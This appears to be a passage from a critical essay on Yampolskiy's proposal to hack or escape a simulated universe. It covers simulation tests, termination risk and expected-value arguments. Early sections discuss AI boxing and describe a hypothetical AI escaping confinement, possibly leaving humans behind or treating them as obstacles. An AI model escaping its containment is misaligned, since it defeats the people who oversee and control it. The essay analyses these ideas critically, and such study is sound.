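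Yampolskiy's concession that higher intelligences can box lower ones changes his argument more than he acknowledges, because it means that some boxes can hold. He can still claim, at most, that nobody can forever contain an AI smarter than themselves. It follows only that an AI built in our world would escape if it became smarter than the simulators and their defences, and we have no idea whether it could.

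The reverse inference is even weaker. Suppose nobody can leave our simulation because its builders are far more intelligent than anything that could exist inside it. This would show that a box can hold when its keepers are smarter than its contents. Researchers who want to box a superintelligence would be less intelligent than the AI, so this would give them no reason to think their box would hold.

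### Would it take us along?

Yampolskiy reasons that an AI able to escape a simulated world could also get us out. Even its ability to do so is doubtful. An AI is already a program, so it may need only a narrow gap and somewhere to run. To take us with it, it would also have to copy billions of human minds and find somewhere to run them, and the gap might close before it could get anyone out.

The AI would also have to want to do this. Wood thinks the outcome could depend on whether we are still trying to confine superintelligent AI as a tool or have learned to coexist and collaborate deeply with it. That is plausible, but he says in the same article that coexistence might go badly, because the AI could make a terrible mistake in an experiment or come to see billions of humans as an obstacle. An AI that saw us that way might leave without us, or use up our world's resources to get out.

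Yampolskiy suggests that escaping the simulation could serve as "plan B" if we cannot control superintelligent machines, but his main hope of escaping is to have a superintelligence break us out. These two roles for AI don't fit together well, because we could hardly count on a machine we had lost control of to carry out our plan B. They are compatible only if the AI happens to care about us even though nobody can make it do so, or if we can get out before it turns on us.

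In his conversation on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy calls for a permanent ban on creating general superintelligence because we would not be able to control it. A government that followed his advice would also give up the best escape route in his paper. He could reply that being stuck in a simulation is much better than being killed in one, and most people would agree.

### What AI safety would gain from a box that holds

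If we learned instead that nobody can ever escape our simulation, this would refute the claim that no box can hold an AI, which would be a real theoretical result. Yampolskiy adds that if we could work out how the simulators achieved such security, it would help us box our own AI.

It is hard to see how we would learn that a simulation is inescapable or how its containment works. A long run of failed escapes wouldn't show that escape is impossible, because the next attempt might find a flaw. The same failures would occur if we were not in a simulation at all. Even if we knew that the containment worked, that wouldn't tell us how. To study the mechanism, we would need access to the simulators' code or hardware, and a simulation that gave us that access might not contain us for long. The containment might also depend on something we couldn't copy, such as the laws of physics in base reality.

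Even a simulation that held forever would protect only the simulators from our AI, because we would be shut in with it. To keep the AI inside and people outside, as researchers want, we would have to build a sealed world of our own for it. We would then face the trade-off that Alfonseca and colleagues describe, because the AI would be useful to us only if we received some output from it, and any output could give it a way to reach us.

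## Can simulation escape be studied as science, and is it safe to try?

The writer Calum Chace reports in *Roman Yampolskiy* that Yampolskiy hopes to use methods from cybersecurity and AI safety to bring the simulation hypothesis into science. Some people dismiss the hypothesis because they think it can't be tested. Hackers probe an unfamiliar system until it does something odd, and Yampolskiy wants to probe our universe in the same way at its smallest scale, that of quantum mechanics. He regards every new quantum experiment as, in effect, an attempt to hack the simulation.

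Yampolskiy hopes physicists will collect enough strange quantum effects to combine them into an attack, much as SethBling combined small glitches in Super Mario World. One such effect is superposition, in which a particle behaves as if it were in several states at once. Another is entanglement, in which distant particles show stronger correlations than any ordinary shared cause could produce. Computer programs already design some quantum experiments, and he expects AI to speed up the search. He would count simply scaling an effect up to everyday size as an exploit.

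The equations of quantum mechanics predict superposition and entanglement, and a bigger superposition would obey the same equations. These effects feel like glitches because we get our expectations from large objects, but a glitch breaks a rule, as when cells in Moravec's story occasionally disobeyed the law that governed all the others. Yampolskiy also cites an experiment from 2000, the delayed-choice quantum eraser, as an apparent case of changing the past. In that experiment, physicists detect some photons and later measure their partners. A striped pattern appears only when they sort the earlier detections by the later measurements, which don't change the detections themselves.

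Wood objects that a "simulator of the gaps" explains no more than a god of the gaps, a God credited with whatever science hasn't yet explained. To do better, Yampolskiy would have to say why the simulators' computer should produce these quantum effects and not others, and then predict a new one. Many quantum systems are also hard to simulate on an ordinary computer, so quantum mechanics would be an odd choice for a programmer using one. Yampolskiy allows that the simulators may have a quantum computer, which would remove this difficulty, but then the effects might only show that the computer is working normally.

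### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

In 2012 the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage proposed a more specific test. Physicists who simulate quarks divide space-time into a grid and calculate only at its points. If simulators did the same for our universe, the grid could leave traces. Waves shorter than about two grid steps could not exist, which would limit a particle's energy. A cubic grid would also not be the same in every direction, so the most energetic particles might arrive unevenly from across the sky.

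The most energetic particles we know of are cosmic rays, which reach about 10¹¹ GeV, roughly a hundred billion times the energy in a proton's mass. A grid must be fine enough to carry them. From the point where the cosmic-ray spectrum cuts off, Beane and his colleagues calculated that the grid spacing b, if there is a grid, can be at most about

b ≈ ħc / (10¹¹ GeV) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. That is about a trillion times smaller than a proton. The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, notes that they thought current technology could find the signal if we live in an "early", low-grade simulation.

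Bostrom doubts that the simulators would use such a crude method. Beane and his colleagues acknowledge that human physicists already use improved grids that remove such traces, and an even grid across the whole observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing power. Bostrom expects advanced simulators to use something more like generative AI, which would give each observer a plausible view and work out details only when somebody looked.

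A failed search therefore counts only against simulations with coarse, simple grids. No experiment could rule out simulation altogether, because the program could supply whatever the experimenters saw. In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that classical computers can't quickly simulate certain quantum systems, and some journalists reported this as proof that we are not simulated. Greene replies that a simulator needs to reproduce only our observations, not the systems themselves.

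Signs of a grid in cosmic rays would make the simulation hypothesis more likely, but they wouldn't prove it. Greene thinks they would, because he considers only two explanations: the grid is a real feature of a simulated world, or the program faked it. He leaves out the possibility that the world isn't simulated and space simply comes in small steps.

Yampolskiy also cites a 2017 proposal by the physicist Thomas Campbell and colleagues. They suppose that a simulation saves computation by determining a result only when a conscious observer can learn it, as a video game draws only what the player can see. They describe experiments that might reveal this, based on the double-slit experiment, the standard demonstration that particles also behave like waves. Yampolskiy's references include a September 2021 news report about physicists with a Kickstarter campaign to test the simulation hypothesis,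 but he gives no results, so the proposal does not yet add any evidence.

### How much could someone inside find out?

Two of Yampolskiy's sources suggest that the search would be hard even if there were something to find. In the study of a game console's processor discussed earlier, Jonas and Kording used a computer model of the chip that let them record every transistor, and they applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains. For example, they disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to one part of a brain, and found some whose loss stopped Donkey Kong but not other games. A transistor does a simple job that has nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that these were "Donkey Kong transistors". A character in Donkey Kong would have to understand the chip with far less data than Jonas and Kording had.

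In 2009 Shay Gueron and Jean-Pierre Seifert proved that, under a standard model of virtual machines (computers imitated by software on other computers), no general procedure can always determine whether a program is running on one. Like the containment theorem, this result only rules out a method that works in every case, and a program can still detect some badly made virtual machines. So we might be able to detect that we are in a simulation if it was made carelessly, but we can't count on detecting one that was made well.

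Bostrom points out that simulators could also stop anomalies from having visible effects, or edit the memories of anyone who noticed one. Our own brains usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, however absurd the dream. He is very sceptical of people who say they have seen glitches, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports in any world. He thinks these are likelier explanations than a real fault, even if we are in a simulation.

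### What the failed attempts show

Yampolskiy lists things people have tried without any visible result. They have prayed aloud, mined bitcoin (which takes a lot of computation), run the Large Hadron Collider and travelled somewhere new on impulse. Someone has said "I no longer consent to being in a simulation". He adds that torture doesn't prompt the simulators to intervene, and that no religion has outcompeted the rest.

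These failures rule out some simulations, such as those whose simulators visibly release anyone who objects. They are only weak evidence against the others, whose simulators might not be watching, might not understand, or might not care. If you think there is a one-in-three chance that we are simulated and that 1% of simulations would respond to a refusal of consent, then getting no response should lower your estimate only from 33.3% to 33.1%.

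Yampolskiy makes a similar point about bitcoin, which may be too small a burden to matter. He also quotes a warning that we may be picturing the simulators as too much like ourselves, with familiar computers and mistakes we could notice. The warning is fair, but it also applies to his hope that the simulation has exploitable bugs, since all the software we know was made in our world.

### How much effort does escape deserve?

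Yampolskiy argues that scholars who give the simulation hypothesis a probability of at least p should think about hacking the simulation "with the same level of commitment". Chace reports the same view, that escape should get as much intellectual effort as the hypothesis itself. Yet Yampolskiy concedes that p is only an upper bound on the chance of finding a way out, which is probably much lower.

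That concession undermines the claim of equal commitment. To succeed, we must be in a simulation, it must have an exit that we could use, and we must find it. If e is the chance that a simulation like ours has such an exit, and f is the chance that we would find it if it did, then

chance of success = p × e × f

If p is 20%, e is 10% and f is 1%, the chance of success is 0.02%, or one in 5,000, which is a thousand times smaller than p. The three starting values are made up, but they are not especially pessimistic.

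Research on the simulation hypothesis can be useful even if we are not simulated. We would still learn something about our future from Bostrom's argument, because one of his other two propositions would have to be true. Escape research has its main benefit only if all three conditions hold.

A small chance of success can justify some work if the benefit is large enough, and Yampolskiy appeals to the "immense benefits" of escaping. If escape were worth a million times the cost of the research, a one in 5,000 chance of success would give an expected benefit of 200 times the cost. But nobody knows what base reality is like, so nobody can say what escape would be worth. This is a better argument for a few papers on a neglected subject than for putting as much effort into escape as has gone into the simulation hypothesis. It also leaves out any harm that trying to escape might cause.

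### Could an experiment end the world?

Yampolskiy worked on this danger before he wrote about escape. He co-authored *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019), which examines which kind of simulation humanity most probably lives in and how the answer affects the risk that someone shuts it down.

Greene argues that even looking for evidence could be dangerous. Simulators who wanted to learn what caused the First World War, for instance, would run history many times with small changes and look for trends. The results would be useful only if the simulated people behaved as real ones would. If the people in one run found physical proof that they were simulated, their history could diverge from anything possible in base reality. The run would then be useless for most purposes other than studying how people react to such news. Programmers today usually stop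 and restart a program that has gone wrong, because that is simpler and safer than repairing it while it runs.

Greene compares the experiment to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the gun doesn't fire, you learn very little, and if it does, you die and can't use the result. He also imagines physicists at the Large Hadron Collider finding a 0.001% chance that their work would cause a giant implosion. The benefits would have to be extreme for the work to continue. Greene thinks simulation experiments don't get this scrutiny because they sound like science fiction, though the people who want to run them presumably take the hypothesis seriously.

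Some readers compare Greene's argument to Pascal's wager, which says we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. Greene answers that he needs only a large, finite loss and a probability that is not negligible. This is a good answer, but he still has to defend the probability. He supports it by extending current programming habits to beings who may not share them, and he calls his conclusions provisional.

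His argument also bears on another of Yampolskiy's ideas, that we could push the probability of being simulated towards 100% by committing ourselves to run enough simulations of the present. Greene imagines Margaret, a computer scientist who can simulate her own past millions of times. Any simulation in which she starts simulations of her own ends at once. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is in base reality and −1 if she is not, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If there are a million simulated Margarets who all choose as the original does, a Margaret who runs the program should expect

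1/1,000,001 − 1,000,000/1,000,001 ≈ −0.999998

This calculation uses evidential decision theory, in which her choice is evidence about where she is. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice count, and there is no stable answer, because the surer she is that she will run the program, the surer she should be that running it will kill her. Greene concludes that she shouldn't run it, and that if the original Margaret reasons the same way, she probably isn't simulated. If the same reasoning applies to us, Yampolskiy's way of raising p would also raise the risk of termination.

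### Would the simulators be so easily surprised?

Scott Alexander's *Don't Fear The Simulators*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2019, replied to a New York Times article that argued against testing whether we live in a simulation. Alexander argues that the simulators would have to monitor us closely to shut us down for finding out, and that anyone watching that closely "probably reads the New York Times". They would know about the experiments years ahead and could fake the results. They would also have run thousands or millions of other worlds, and people in many of them must have had the same idea. Alexander doubts that the simulators would destroy every civilisation that reached this stage when they could correct the flaw once.

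His reply answers Greene's worry well, because a faked result would keep simulated history on course and preserve the data. But it assumes that the simulators are paying attention. One of his readers, who had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them, pictured the simulator as a student who looks at the output only after the run ends. Such a student would neither fake our results nor interrupt us for discovering the truth.

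Alexander's argument is less reassuring for someone trying to escape. If the simulators can fake the result of any experiment, they can presumably also block an exploit. If they can't, they have a reason to shut the simulation down, since an intruder on their computer is a bigger problem than a spoiled history. Bostrom compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together hoping for a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could. Yampolskiy suggests hiding escape plans with quantum encryption, but in a full simulation the simulators' computer also runs the planners' minds, so the simulators might be able to read the plans there.

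The danger changes the earlier calculation. Let V be the value of escaping, L the loss if the simulators shut us down, and q the chance that our attempts make them do so, given that we are simulated. Leaving aside the cost of the research, the attempt is worth making only if

p × e × f × V > p × q × L

Since p is on both sides, it cancels, so someone who is nearly certain that we are simulated has no more reason to accept the gamble than someone who thinks it unlikely. With the earlier numbers, e × f is one in a thousand. If being shut down is as bad as escaping is good, a shutdown risk q above one in a thousand makes the attempt a bad bet. We don't know whether q is above that, and we have no obvious way to measure it safely.

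### Why our survival proves little

Yampolskiy says that the many papers on the simulation hypothesis have "experimentally demonstrated" that suspecting we live in a simulation doesn't trigger a shutdown. He adds that publishing his own paper doesn't appear to have ended the world either. He says, mostly seriously, that he and Bostrom have both put humanity at some risk, however small.

But nobody could have survived a shutdown to observe it. Suppose someone publishes the paper in each of a thousand simulated worlds, and the simulators shut down 900 of them. People in the remaining hundred would see that publication did no harm, just as they would if the simulators had spared all thousand. So people can't estimate the danger by counting the times they have survived.

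Survival might still be slight evidence of safety. Greene treats the click of an empty chamber in Russian roulette as weak evidence that the gun is unloaded, even though only a player who survives can draw a conclusion. If a coin toss determined whether a six-chamber revolver held one bullet, a click would lower the chance that it was loaded only from 50% to about 45%, so pulling the trigger again would still be dangerous.

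Greene's theory predicts that papers are safe, so publication is also the wrong test of it. People in base reality can wonder whether they are simulated and write the same arguments, so philosophy doesn't make a simulated history diverge from a real one. Bostrom agrees. Yampolskiy's paper contains no working exploit, and someone in base reality could have written it. A working exploit would be different, and Yampolskiy says people should treat the details of one as hazardous information.

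He also considers the possibility that the simulators did shut us down, then restarted the world with better security or wiped our memories. No observation could refute this, so researchers can't test it.

### Who has taken up the idea?

The paper seems to have had little influence on research so far. Wood and Chace have discussed it at some length, but Yampolskiy thanks both of them in his acknowledgements for helpful discussions, so they aren't fully independent. The magazine version isn't independent coverage either, because it is Yampolskiy's own text. A reader commenting on the journal's LessWrong notice disputed the premise that AI can't be contained. Bostrom warns against trying to "hack the simulation" in his 2025 FAQ, but he cites Greene on the danger and doesn't mention Yampolskiy.
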